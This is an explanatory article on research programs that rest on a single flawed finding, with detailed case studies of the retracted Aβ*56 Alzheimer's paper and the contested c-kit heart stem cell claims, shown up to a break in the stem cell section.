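# Research programs built on a single flawed finding

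## What does it mean for a research program to rest on one finding?

A research program is a body of studies, usually by several laboratories over several years, that share a subject and a set of assumptions. Most programs draw on many results and would survive the loss of any one of them, but a few depend on a single result. One group publishes a striking observation, other groups accept it and study its implications, and after some years doctoral theses, grants and even clinical trials are based on it. Then the observation turns out to be wrong. Well-documented cases include Aβ\*56, a protein cluster once blamed for memory loss in Alzheimer's disease; stem cells that supposedly rebuilt heart muscle; the molecular transistors of the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön; polywater, an alleged new form of water; and an electrical measurement that seemed to reveal Majorana states, which physicists wanted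 for quantum computers. The problem also has a newer form, because AI systems now carry out chains of research steps in which each result is a premise for the next.

A foundational finding is a result that later studies assume without testing again. Its dependent work is the later studies, trials or grants that would lose their conclusion, design or justification without it. Reliance is the dependence of this work on the finding, and a citation alone does not establish it.

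A direct replication repeats a study's procedure to see whether the original result returns. An extension study assumes the result and asks a further question about it, such as which dose works best or which molecule carries the effect. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, made a similar distinction between experiments of testing and experiments of application. As an example of application, he described someone who wants to light an electric bulb and measures the voltage of the batteries at hand. The measurement relies on accepted electrical theory and does not test it. Extension studies use the original finding in much the same way, so a field can publish hundreds of them without checking whether the original effect exists.

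### The test of reliance

Readers can judge whether a later paper relies on a finding by considering what the paper would lose without it. It may lose its conclusion. It may keep a conclusion of its own but lose the basis for its design, such as the choice of material, the dose, or the number of samples. Or it may lose only its opening explanation of why the subject is interesting, leaving its data and argument intact.

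In an invented example, a laboratory reports that a soil bacterium, strain B, raises the share of wheat seedlings that survive a drought from 40 to 80 percent. Six papers cite the report. Years later, researchers find that more of the treated seedlings survived only because their pots held more water, and that strain B does nothing.

| Citing paper | What it takes from the finding | What remains without it |
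|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast of harvests in a dry region if farmers sow treated seed | The survival rate of 80 percent | Nothing of the forecast |
| 2. Chemical study concluding that a sugar from strain B protects the wheat | The protection itself | The sugar measurements, but not the conclusion |
| 3. Comparison of two fungicides on wheat in drought, with strain B in every pot | The number of survivors to plan for | A fair comparison on half the expected plants |
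| 4. Study of a drought gene in barley | One sentence in the introduction | Everything |
| 5. History of soil microbiology | An entry in a timeline | Everything but the entry |
| 6. Study of maize roots | A remark that strain B might be worth trying | Everything but the remark |

Six papers cite the finding, but three of them only mention it. Papers 1 and 2 depend on it for their conclusions, which fall without it. Paper 3 depends on it for its design, so someone has to go back and check its result. Both fungicide groups received the same bacterium, so a difference between them would still be real. If the paper reported no difference, though, it could easily have missed a modest effect, because the missing plants left the experiment at half its planned size.

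Fu and Schneider developed a version of this test in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*. They call a citation a keystone when it supports a statement whose unreliability would threaten the argument for one of the citing paper's main findings. Citations that only explain the motivation for the study do not count. They tried the method on a programming error that chemists reported in 2019. A widely used set of scripts for calculating nuclear magnetic resonance shifts gave different answers on different operating systems, because the systems sort files in different orders. Chemists compare calculated shifts with measured ones to decide which structure a molecule has, so a calculation error can lead them to the wrong structure. One headline referred to errors in more than 100 studies.

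The chemists who found the error had named ten papers as affected, but Fu and Schneider judged that six of them were not. Three had cited the protocol only for a curve-fitting step, two had used a stage that comes before the faulty script, and one had only mentioned it as a success. The other four had used the calculated shifts to support findings in their abstracts or conclusions. Even these might be sound, since none stated which operating system its authors had used. Ten papers, read by one chemist, are too few to give a general rate. But they show that a list of citing papers can badly overstate the damage, and that judging which papers are affected takes knowledge of the subject.

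A study can depend on earlier work as heavily through its design as through a conclusion. Fu and Schneider also analyzed a 2012 mouse study of tau, a protein that forms tangles in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The study relied on earlier papers to validate the two parent strains of its mice, and on another to validate the antibody it used to check where human tau appeared. A fault in any of these would have entered the new study through its materials. Fu and Schneider's analysis separates statements that cite a single source from statements that cite several, since losing one of several sources is less of a risk to the argument.

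Citation counts are a poor guide to how much research depends on a finding. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed citing authors for *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* and found that 54 percent of citations reflected little or no influence on the citing work, though highly cited papers drew a larger share of the influential citations. Even an influential citation doesn't establish reliance, since a paper can inspire a study that would stand without it.

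Fu and Schneider set motivation aside, which is sensible for papers, but it matters for clinical trials and grants. Patients accept a trial's risks because of the finding, and if the finding is wrong, the reason for exposing them is no longer valid, however sound the trial's own data. A trial or grant that exists because of the finding therefore counts as dependent work, while a paper with one motivating sentence does not. Work can also depend on a finding indirectly. An economist who uses the harvest forecast from paper 1 depends on strain B, perhaps without ever citing the original report. In *Addressing unreliability propagation in scientific digital libraries*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) use the term "second-generation errors" for the mistakes scientists make when they build on a source whose fault nobody caught.

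### Four kinds of flaw

Fabrication means inventing or altering data, as Schön did. An artifact is a signal from the apparatus, sample or analysis that researchers mistake for the effect under study, as with polywater, where the signal came from impurities. Selective reporting means leaving out real measurements, so the rest give a false picture, as in the 2018 paper on Majorana conductance, whose plots omitted part of the data. The last kind is misreading a real signal. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier correctly found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than standard theory predicted, but he attributed this to an unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist.

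Real cases can mix these kinds, but distinguishing them is useful because different checks catch different flaws. Direct replication works well against fabrication. An invented effect is unlikely to reappear when other laboratories repeat the experiment, so a successful replication is strong evidence against fraud. Replication can fail badly against an artifact, because a laboratory that copies the procedure faithfully may also copy the contamination. A selectively reported effect may reappear occasionally, and only the complete data show how rarely it does. A misread signal reappears every time, so replication is weak evidence against misinterpretation, and only a different type of experiment can separate the rival explanations.

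A journal can issue an expression of concern to tell readers that a paper is in doubt while it decides what to do, or a retraction to withdraw the paper from the scientific record. Many journals follow the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). The 2019 version, as quoted by Fu and Schneider, reserves retraction for articles so flawed that readers cannot rely on their findings. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the 2025 revision also recommends retraction where nobody can verify who wrote a paper, or where authors concealed their use of AI. COPE issued separate guidance on expressions of concern at the same time. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* recommends that guidance to editors who face doubts about old articles with no surviving data.

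Neither notice is a reliable guide to whether a finding is true. A journal may retract a paper whose central claim is correct, and many false findings never receive a notice because scientists just stop using them.

### Why researchers protect a finding

Paper 3 in the wheat example planned for 80 percent survival and got 40, which was a warning. One possible explanation was that strain B does nothing. Others were a hot greenhouse, salty soil or a dead batch of bacteria, and most experimenters would have suspected those first.

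Duhem explained why logic permits this. No prediction follows from one hypothesis alone. Write F for the finding, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions (the soil was normal, the bacteria were alive, the thermometer worked) and O for the expected observation. The reasoning then runs:

- If F and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
- O did not occur.
- So at least one of F, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

The experiment does not show which assumption is wrong. Duhem's own example comes from optics. The physicist Otto Wiener set out to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarized light vibrates, and the light bands implied by that claim did not appear. Henri Poincaré then showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by giving up a different assumption, about which form of energy the intensity of light measures. Duhem was writing about physical theories, not single laboratory results,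 but the same logic applies to both.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is often the right choice. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's law of gravitation and questioned the assumed number of planets. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted place.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it is reasonable to blame a failed replication on the laboratory rather than the finding. Suppose that a finding has a 95 percent chance of being true, that a laboratory has an 80 percent chance of getting every other condition right, and that the effect appears only if both hold. After one failure, the finding still has a 79 percent chance of being true, and the fault most likely lies in the laboratory. A second failure, in an independent laboratory, lowers that chance to 43 percent, and a third lowers it to 13 percent. But if the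 finding deserved only a 50 percent chance at the start, because one group had seen it once, a single failure should lower that to 17 percent. Researchers who assume 95 percent out of habit will excuse failures that should have led them to abandon the finding. Researchers can also go wrong when three laboratories each know only of their own failure. Each can reasonably blame its own conditions, even though the three failures together leave the finding only a 13 percent chance of being true.

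The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this protective habit part of his account of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he appraised whole research programs, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists in the program adjust the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos thought this was legitimate because every theory faces unexplained results from the start, and scientists who had to abandon a theory at the first one would have given up Newton's physics almost immediately.

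He did require a program to be progressive, meaning that its successive versions predict new facts that its rivals do not, and that some of those predictions come true. A program is degenerating if it makes no new predictions or if they keep failing. The prediction of Neptune was a progressive success. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet. The anomaly stayed unexplained until Einstein's general relativity accounted for it without an extra planet.

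Protecting the hard core becomes a problem when it includes a single finding that hasn't been tested enough to justify the protection. Newton's laws had a long record of successful prediction, but a laboratory result may gain the same standing only because many papers assume it. Duhem observed that physicists of any period accept certain elements without testing them and look for the fault elsewhere. Such a program can seem healthy to the researchers working in it. Lakatos described programs that end up solving only problems they have created themselves. In the wheat example, these would be studies of why strain B fails in clay, why it fails above 25 degrees, and why it works for one supplier's seed and not another's. Each study is publishable but narrows the claim a little without predicting anything new.

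No rule determines when scientists should give up a research program. Duhem left the decision to physicists' "good sense," which vanity and interest can cloud. Jean-Baptiste Biot kept correcting the particle theory of light and abandoned it only when Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, though logic did not require him to. Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, raised the same problem with the idea of degenerating programs. If scientists must leave such programs, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may stay, the label gives them no guidance. One program that did recover was the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ. Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, classed it as degenerating in 1974, but in 1987 James Flynn's evidence of large IQ gains between generations, far too fast for genetic change, put it back in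 the lead.

A single finding is easier to deal with than a theory in one respect, because researchers can repeat the original procedure with the raw data open to inspection and the samples checked for contamination. This will not expose every misreading, but it tests the finding itself, which adjusting the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions never does.

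## How much Alzheimer's research rested on Aβ\*56?

Most Alzheimer's research depended little on Aβ\*56, though the discoverers' own later papers about it depended on it almost entirely. Several laboratories looked for Aβ\*56 after its discovery and failed to find it, but most never published the attempt. The paper that introduced it stayed in good standing for 16 years and gathered about 2,300 citations. *Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022), an investigation for the journal *Science*, then reported evidence that someone had doctored the paper's images, and described this as a threat to the field's dominant theory.

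Amyloid-beta is a short protein fragment, cut from a larger protein, that builds up into the plaques seen in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Oligomers are small clusters of these fragments that stay dissolved instead of settling into plaques. A Western blot uses an electric current to pull the proteins in a sample through a gel, which sorts them by size, and then marks the protein of interest with antibodies so that it shows up as a band. The band's position indicates the protein's size, and its darkness roughly indicates the amount.

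### What the 2006 paper claimed

In the mid-1990s Karen Ashe, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, created a mouse called Tg2576 that produces human amyloid-beta and becomes forgetful. Its memory problems were puzzling because they began at about six months of age, long before plaques appeared and without any loss of nerve cells, according to a 2006 article on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers. Researchers suspected that an oligomer was the cause, but nobody knew which one.

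Sylvain Lesné, a young scientist in Ashe's laboratory, seemed to have found it. Lesné, Koh and colleagues (2006), in *A specific amyloid-β protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*, compared brain extracts from mice of different ages. According to a later review, *Alzheimer's disease: synaptic dysfunction and Aβ*, single fragments and clusters of three and six were present before memory declined, while clusters of nine and twelve appeared at about the age when it did. The cluster of twelve was named Aβ\*56 because it weighed about 56 kilodaltons. Its level tracked poor memory more closely than that of any other size.

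Because a correlation like this doesn't show that the oligomer does any harm, the team purified Aβ\*56 from the brains of forgetful mice and injected it into the brains of healthy young rats that had already learned their way around a maze. The rats were then much worse at remembering things such as the location of a hidden platform. According to Piller, nobody had previously proved that any single known oligomer directly caused cognitive decline.

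The injection experiment made the paper famous, but it depended heavily on Lesné's work. Ming Teng Koh and Michela Gallagher ran the rat tests, while Lesné planned, performed and analyzed the protein experiments, including the purification. Another co-author, Austin Yang, analyzed the purified material by mass spectrometry, but readers relied mainly on Lesné's preparation and blots to know what the rats were injected with. So although the rats may well have become forgetful, the paper could still be wrong about the cause.

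### How the altered images came to light

Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, made the discovery partly by accident. In 2021 a lawyer paid him $18,000 to examine the research behind simufilam, an unrelated Alzheimer's drug. The lawyer's clients would profit if the developer's share price fell. While looking for comparable cases on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, Schrag found complaints about blots in articles by Lesné, whom he had never heard of. He widened his search and eventually reached the 2006 paper. Schrag says he earned nothing for his later work on Lesné.

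Bands from different proteins may look alike but shouldn't match in fine detail. Schrag took two suspicious sets of bands, matched their contrast, gave each set its own color and laid one over the other, so that identical areas turned yellow. He then calculated how closely they matched and got 0.98, where 1 means identical. Such a close match is very unlikely for bands that formed separately. These bands did not represent Aβ\*56, but Schrag found others whose alteration could have made Aβ\*56 look more abundant than it was.

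Ashe answered by posting parts of the original blots. They lacked some of the cut marks Schrag had noticed in the printed version, which suggested that image processing, not tampering, had produced those marks. But Schrag thought the originals were more incriminating because they showed bands copied from neighboring areas. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading advocate of the oligomer hypothesis, agreed with him. Two independent image analysts, Elisabeth Bik and Jana Christopher, also supported most of Schrag's findings. Schrag and Bik identified more than 20 suspect papers by Lesné, 10 of them about Aβ\*56.

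*Nature* warned readers in July 2022 that it was investigating the figures, but the retraction came two years later. Ashe first asked for a correction. According to the *Science* news story *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*, she said that *Nature* had declined to publish one, which left retraction as the only option.

*Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cited signs of "excessive manipulation, including splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool" and said the data could not be verified from the surviving records. Ashe and five co-authors agreed to the retraction. Lesné disagreed, and Yang did not reply to the editors. By then Yang worked at the National Institutes of Health, where he was the program officer for a grant that Lesné received in May 2022, four months after Schrag had reported his concerns to the agency.

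The note does not identify who altered the images. The University of Minnesota reviewed two of them and closed the review without a finding of misconduct, but its statement did not mention several other disputed figures in the paper. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025) that the university later alerted journals to "data integrity concerns" in four more papers Lesné co-authored, and recommended retraction where appropriate. He resigned effective March 1, 2025, and the university did not say why.

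More retractions followed in 2025. *The Journal of Neuroscience* withdrew a Lesné paper with 287 citations, according to The Transmitter's *Neuropathologist not guilty of research misconduct, says university probe*. *Science Signaling* retracted a 2017 paper that connected Aβ\*56 to the tangle-forming protein tau. Lesné objected to that retraction too, according to a news summary reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Alzheimer's Paper Retracted; Lipoic Acid and MS; Botched Autism Drug Rollout*.

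In 2026 *Neurobiology of Aging* withdrew a 2011 paper by Ashe, Lesné and others because it contained an image duplicated from the 2006 paper, according to *Retraction notice to "Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers"* (Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2026). Piller had described what seems to be the same duplication in July 2022, more than three and a half years before the withdrawal, which Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026) dates to the end of March 2026.

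### What would have been lost without it

Scientists disagree about how much the paper mattered. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, told Piller it had given the amyloid and oligomer hypotheses an "important boost" at a time of growing doubt. He also believed other scientists had wasted money and thought by starting from its results. Donna Wilcock, an Alzheimer's expert then at the University of Kentucky, said the paper had upended the field and sent many investigators looking for heavier oligomers.

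Many oligomer researchers rejected this account. In the comments published with Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ\*56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen wrote that the field would have developed no differently without the paper. Dominic Walsh of Brigham and Women's Hospital thought it had little effect on either hypothesis. Charles Glabe of the University of California, Irvine, who co-authored the 2006 paper and supplied one of its antibodies, also doubted that it had a lasting effect. He recalled that many laboratories were describing oligomers at the time, each with its own size, shape and name. Selkoe and Cummings, in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, told *Science* that the paper had minimal, if any, impact on the amyloid hypothesis.

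Some of these scientists had a stake in the answer. Walsh worked for Biogen, Selkoe was a director of Prothena Biosciences, and Jeffrey Cummings had consulted for dozens of drug companies. Readers can judge for themselves by applying the test of reliance, which means asking what each body of work would lose without Aβ\*56.

The amyloid hypothesis, which says that a build-up of amyloid-beta triggers Alzheimer's, depends very little on Aβ*56. In 1984, scientists identified amyloid-beta as the main component of plaques, and in 1991 they traced an inherited form of the disease to mutations in the gene for amyloid-beta's precursor protein. Even the more specific idea that oligomers cause the damage dates back to at least 1998, when the future founders of Acumen Pharmaceuticals proposed it.

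The hypothesis still faces serious objections, which don't depend on whether the images in the 2006 paper were genuine. Most drugs aimed at amyloid had failed by 2022. Glabe thought scientists had settled on oligomers partly by default, because genetic evidence implicated amyloid-beta but plaques matched patients' symptoms poorly.

The design of lecanemab, its trial results and the reason for testing it do not depend on Aβ\*56. Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that modestly slows cognitive decline but can cause serious, sometimes fatal, brain swelling and bleeding. It came from research on the Arctic mutation, an inherited change in amyloid-beta that encourages soluble clusters heavier than 75 kilodaltons. Researchers at Uppsala University described this effect in 2001 and later developed the mouse antibody against such clusters from which lecanemab is derived. An Uppsala scientist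 who co-founded the company BioArctic recounted this history on Alzforum and said he had found the 2006 claim of a single toxic oligomer highly unlikely when he first read it.

BioCentury's *Suspect papers on β-amyloid have little bearing on Alzheimer's therapies* (2022) reported that none of the amyloid therapies in development depended on Aβ\*56. Selkoe and Cummings added that no patients had entered trials because of it. The University of Minnesota filed a patent application describing Aβ\*56, with Lesné and Ashe as inventors, but this doesn't seem to have led to a trial. Ashe has complained that drug companies pursued the wrong form of amyloid-beta, and that no clinical trial has targeted the class of oligomers that she says includes Aβ\*56.

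The Ashe and Lesné laboratories' own papers depended on the finding far more. A 2013 paper reported that Aβ\*56 levels were negligible in the brains of children and young adults, higher in people in their forties, and steadily rising after that. It suggested that Aβ\*56 might contribute to Alzheimer's at a very early stage. The 2017 paper claimed that Aβ\*56 changes signals in nerve cells in a way that leads tau to clump. Both relied on the team's ability to recognize one particular oligomer by its band on a blot. If the band was something else, the 2013 measurements would describe an unknown protein, and neither paper's conclusion about Aβ\*56 would hold.

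In 2019, before Schrag raised his concerns, Ashe's group published evidence that the bands it had reported as Aβ\*56 in human spinal fluid might have come from fragments of the larger precursor protein. A second paper that year reported that a common detection method, and a protein shed by laboratory beads, could produce false bands in blots of brain tissue. Some of the earlier Aβ\*56 bands may therefore have been artifacts, whether or not any images were doctored.

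Outside Minnesota, little published work seems to have depended on Aβ\*56, since only a handful of other groups reported detecting it. But the claim took up other scientists' time in ways that a citation search would miss. A group in Düsseldorf complained on Alzforum that journal reviewers had repeatedly asked for proof of Aβ\*56 in samples containing oligomers. The group never could show it clearly.

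Südhof and Wilcock can therefore be right that the paper was influential, even though the field did not depend on it. If a laboratory looked for heavy oligomers because of the paper and properly characterized a different one, its result would still be valid even if the paper's own finding were wrong.

### What 2,300 citations and $287 million measure

Piller reported that about 2,300 articles had cited the paper, and that only four other basic research reports on Alzheimer's published since 2006 had been cited more often. The citations show that the paper was well known, but many of those articles may mention Aβ\*56 only in passing. Selkoe had cited the paper at least 13 times, although he had reported in 2008 that he could not find Aβ\*56.

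The funding figure is even less specific to Aβ\*56. Annual NIH support for projects labeled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's" rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. These keywords would also match grants to study pairs of amyloid-beta fragments or develop an antibody against much larger clusters, even if the applicants thought Aβ\*56 was an artifact. Acumen's founders counted more than 5,000 articles on amyloid-beta oligomers since 1998, so interest in the subject had many sources. The paper may have contributed to the growth in funding, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the growth.

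Measuring how much funding depended on Aβ\*56 would mean reading the grant applications and adding up the grants whose aims required Aβ\*56 to exist or to harm memory. The total would almost certainly be far below $287 million. It would probably include much of the Aβ\*56 work at Minnesota, and perhaps some failed attempts elsewhere to find the oligomer.

### Why the claim stood for 16 years

Many specialists doubted Aβ\*56 from the start. A researcher at Lund University posted a long list of concerns on Alzforum in 2006, and one at University College London recalled conversations about failed replications around the time the paper appeared. Christian Haass in Munich was skeptical and never started a project on it. Colin Masters in Melbourne was somewhat surprised by the published gels, because neither his group nor others had seen such bands before, and he never relied on the data.

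A group at the Uniformed Services University in Maryland tried to reproduce the blots for about a year before moving on. Walsh's group searched for Aβ\*56 in mice and in human brains. Ashe sent Walsh detailed protocols, and the two sides held conference calls to work out what his laboratory was doing wrong. He eventually gave up and dismissed Aβ\*56 as an artifact, though he did not suspect dishonesty until 2022.

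The conference calls show Duhem's problem in practice. Oligomers are unstable and can change into other oligomers during sample preparation, so a laboratory that finds nothing may have destroyed what it was looking for. Ashe still describes Aβ\*56 as "frustratingly elusive" for similar reasons. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim that Aβ\*56 exists very hard to refute. One commenter on Alzforum had heard that an unusual overnight step in Lesné's preparation produced the oligomer. That would explain why others could not find it without following his protocol exactly, but it would also mean that Aβ\*56 might not exist in a living brain.

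Laboratories rarely repeated one another's experiments exactly. In its 2013 article *Aβ\*56 Found in Human CSF, Correlates With Tau?*, Alzforum noted that laboratories in this field tended to stick to their own methods instead of adopting and comparing one another's. If a laboratory using a different method failed to reproduce a result, the failure could always be due to the method.

Few groups published their failures, so each knew little beyond its own experience and some gossip. Piller's sources blamed this on journals' lack of interest in negative results and researchers' reluctance to contradict a famous investigator. Ashe had an excellent reputation, and Walsh still described her as rigorous after the allegations came out.

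Selkoe and his co-authors did report in two 2008 papers that they had not found Aβ\*56 in human brain extracts or spinal fluid. But both papers were mainly about amyloid-beta dimers, which are pairs of fragments, and their titles gave no sign of a failed search for Aβ\*56. They also tested human material, while the 2006 claim concerned Tg2576 mice, so someone could accept the failures and still believe the original result. Walsh and Selkoe also co-authored a 2009 study of mice, which was closer to the original work, and Walsh says the search for Aβ\*56 in mice failed too.

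Selkoe and Cummings argue that the field "policed itself" because researchers had determined by 2008 that the findings could not be replicated. This is only partly convincing, because a field has not corrected an error if only people who attend the relevant conferences know about it. Many specialists did stop believing in Aβ\*56, which probably kept the damage small. But reviewers were still asking the Düsseldorf group for it, and papers on it kept appearing. As late as 2020, the review *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers* described its toxicity to nerve cells as generally accepted.

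The images were available for inspection all along, but few people looked closely. A former member of Lesné's laboratory said several people there ran experiments and produced blots, but that Lesné prepared all the images for their joint papers. A co-author of the 2017 paper said collaborators who see only a finished PDF can rarely tell whether someone has altered a blot. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, said publishers began paying more attention to image manipulation only around 2017.

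Before Lesné moved to Minnesota, Denis Vivien, who worked with him in France, doubted some of the images Lesné had supplied for a joint paper and asked other students to repeat the experiments. They could not reproduce the results. Vivien withdrew the paper before publication and broke off contact with Lesné, but he lacked firm proof of misconduct. Because the paper was never published, Ashe's readers had no public record that might have warned them.

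### Ashe's defense and the 2024 paper

Ashe accepts that several figures in the 2006 paper contain manipulated images and takes responsibility as its senior author, though she says she did not know about the manipulation until 2022. She maintains that it did not change the conclusions. She wrote on Alzforum that her staff regularly detect Aβ\*56 in some mice from two strains.

Her main evidence is a 2024 paper by Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues, *Aβ\*56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice*, published in *iScience* three months before the retraction. The team examined brain extracts from three strains of mice, including Tg2576. They separated the proteins by size in more than one way and used antibodies that recognize different parts of amyloid-beta, a sensible response to the false bands of 2019. They reported that Aβ\*56 contains the standard forms of amyloid-beta and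 appears before mature plaques. They also purified the oligomer from mice with the Alzheimer's-like condition and found that it impaired memory in young, healthy mice.

Schrag disputed Ashe's conclusions about the 2024 paper in detailed comments on PubPeer, and Wilcock called its claim to have replicated the 2006 findings "an overstatement." Wilcock had already objected in 2022 to studies that claim to use purified Aβ\*56. She argued that a purified sample can still contain several kinds of oligomer, so an experimenter who sees memory loss can't be sure which kind caused it. The two studies also injected different animals, rats in 2006 and mice in 2024. The 2024 findings in mice could be correct without showing that the rats in 2006 received what the experimenters thought they did.

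The greater weakness is that the evidence comes from the laboratory that made the original claim. A careful repetition there has some value, especially without Lesné among the authors, but it cannot reveal an error that the laboratory's methods introduce every time. The group's later paper, *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß\*56 is associated with Alzheimer's dementia independently of amyloid pathology* (Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe, 2025), examined brain samples from deceased elderly people and reported a connection between the oligomer and dementia. That study extends the work to human tissue but doesn't answer the doubts about the mice. A stronger test would have another laboratory purify the oligomer by Ashe's current protocol and inject it without knowing which animals received it, with all the original blots open to inspection.

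## How did unconfirmed heart stem cells reach patients?

Selkoe and Cummings wrote in defense of their field that no patient had entered a trial because of Aβ\*56, but patients did enter trials because of the heart stem cells reported by Piero Anversa. Anversa worked at New York Medical College and, from 2007, at Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. In 2001 his group reported that certain bone marrow cells rebuild damaged heart muscle in mice. By the end of that year, according to Reuters (2022), the German researcher Bodo-Eckehard Strauer had injected adult stem cells into a human heart. Two prominent attempts to reproduce the mouse result failed in 2004, but by then doctors had completed several clinical trials.

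### Two claims about c-kit cells

A heart attack kills the muscle supplied by a blocked artery, and the body fills the gap with scar tissue that can't contract. For decades most scientists believed that the heart could not repair this damage. Anversa's first claim, published in *Nature* in 2001, was that bone marrow cells could repair it. The cells carried c-kit, a surface protein that receives growth signals and that researchers use to pick out blood-forming stem cells. When injected into the damaged hearts of mice, they reportedly turned into new muscle. That August, the group's follow-up study, *Mobilized bone marrow cells repair the infarcted heart, improving function and survival* (Orlic, Kajstura and colleagues, 2001), reported repair by marrow cells that had traveled through the bloodstream.

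The second claim, published in *Cell* in 2003, was that the adult heart contains its own c-kit stem cells. According to the review *Cell Therapy in the Treatment of Coronary Heart Disease*, the group reasoned that if c-kit marks stem cells in blood, it might mark them in the heart too. The cells lacked the usual markers of blood stem cells, and in a dish they began to develop into heart muscle and blood vessel tissues. After the cells were transplanted into rats, up to 70 percent of the affected muscle reportedly recovered.

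The heart could have its own stem cells even if marrow cells never become muscle, so evidence against the marrow claim did not refute the later claim about heart stem cells.

### The failed repetitions of 2004

*Nature* published two negative studies in 2004. In *Haematopoietic stem cells adopt mature haematopoietic fates in ischaemic myocardium*, Balsam, Wagers and colleagues took c-kit marrow cells from mice whose cells glow green and injected them into the damaged hearts of ordinary mice. After 10 days the hearts contained many green cells, but by 30 days few remained. The green cells made no heart proteins, and most carried markers of ordinary blood cells. The team also joined pairs of mice so that they shared a blood supply, and found that no heart muscle in one mouse had come from the other's blood. The second study, by Charles Murry and colleagues, also used genetic markers and concluded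 that blood-forming stem cells do not turn into heart muscle.

Anversa's side answered with a new experiment, reported in *Bone Marrow Cells Differentiate in Cardiac Cell Lineages After Infarction* (2005). Kajstura, Rota and colleagues blamed the negative results on technique. A mouse's heart beats about 600 times a minute and the wall of its main pumping chamber is less than a millimeter thick, so they expected half of all injections to miss. They mixed fluorescent beads with the cells to see which injections had worked. They found beads in 20 of 37 mice, and reported new muscle in all 20 and in none of the other 17. Kajstura and colleagues said there was no precedent for the claim by Balsam's team that every injection had succeeded. They also argued that the other laboratories' frozen tissue slices were too poor to reveal new muscle cells, which are very small at first.

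The reply also addressed cell fusion, in which a marrow cell merges with an existing muscle cell and the merged cell looks like new muscle from the donor. The group put male cells into female mice and counted sex chromosomes. A fused cell should carry extra X chromosomes, but the new muscle cells reportedly had one X and one Y, like the donor's cells.

This was a sensible test, but the results needed independent confirmation. The group injected about 100,000 cells per mouse and reported roughly 2.5 million new muscle cells five days later. Even if every injected cell had survived and become muscle, each would have had to divide more than four times in five days. The experiment also stopped at ten days, when Balsam's mice still had plenty of green cells, so it did not show that the new muscle lasted.

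### Tracing the heart's own cells

Much of this dispute was about staining. Fluorescent antibodies mark muscle proteins in a thin slice of heart, and an observer judges whether the same cell also shows a sign of its origin, such as a Y chromosome. Overlapping cells can look like one cell, and tissue can fluoresce on its own. A stain also shows only which of the heart's own cells carry c-kit now, not what their descendants become.

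In *c-kit+ Cells Minimally Contribute Cardiomyocytes to the Heart* (2014), van Berlo, Kanisicak and colleagues used lineage tracing, which marks a cell's DNA so that its descendants inherit the mark. They inserted the gene for Cre, an enzyme that cuts DNA at chosen sites, into the mouse gene for c-kit, so any cell that switched on c-kit also made Cre. The mice also carried a gene for a fluorescent protein, kept silent by a stretch of DNA in front of it. Cre removes that stretch permanently, so the cell and all its descendants glow, even after they stop making c-kit. In a second version, Cre worked only when the mice received the drug tamoxifen, so the team could start the marking in adulthood. The share of heart muscle cells that glow is an estimate of the share descended from c-kit cells.

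That share was about 0.03 percent or less, and below about 0.008 percent after allowing for fusion. The c-kit cells did produce many of the cells that line blood vessels, so the marking worked in at least some of them. The study came from Jeffery Molkentin's laboratory at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. In 2015 a similar experiment, *Resident c-kit+ cells in the heart are not cardiac stem cells*, put the share below 0.015 percent. The researchers also did the reverse, marking muscle cells, and found 20 to 30 per heart that had c-kit switched on. Some of the rare glowing cells may therefore have been muscle from the start.

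Bernardo Nadal-Ginard, a co-author of the 2001 paper, told Grens (2014), in *More Doubt Cast Over Cardiac Stem Cells*, that the discrepancies were real and offered to work with Molkentin to resolve them. A 2013 study gave his side some support, reporting that mice could not regenerate heart muscle after researchers killed their dividing c-kit cells. But the treatment also killed other dividing cells, as the review *Cardiac regeneration following myocardial infarction* points out, so the study couldn't show that the c-kit cells were the ones needed for regeneration.

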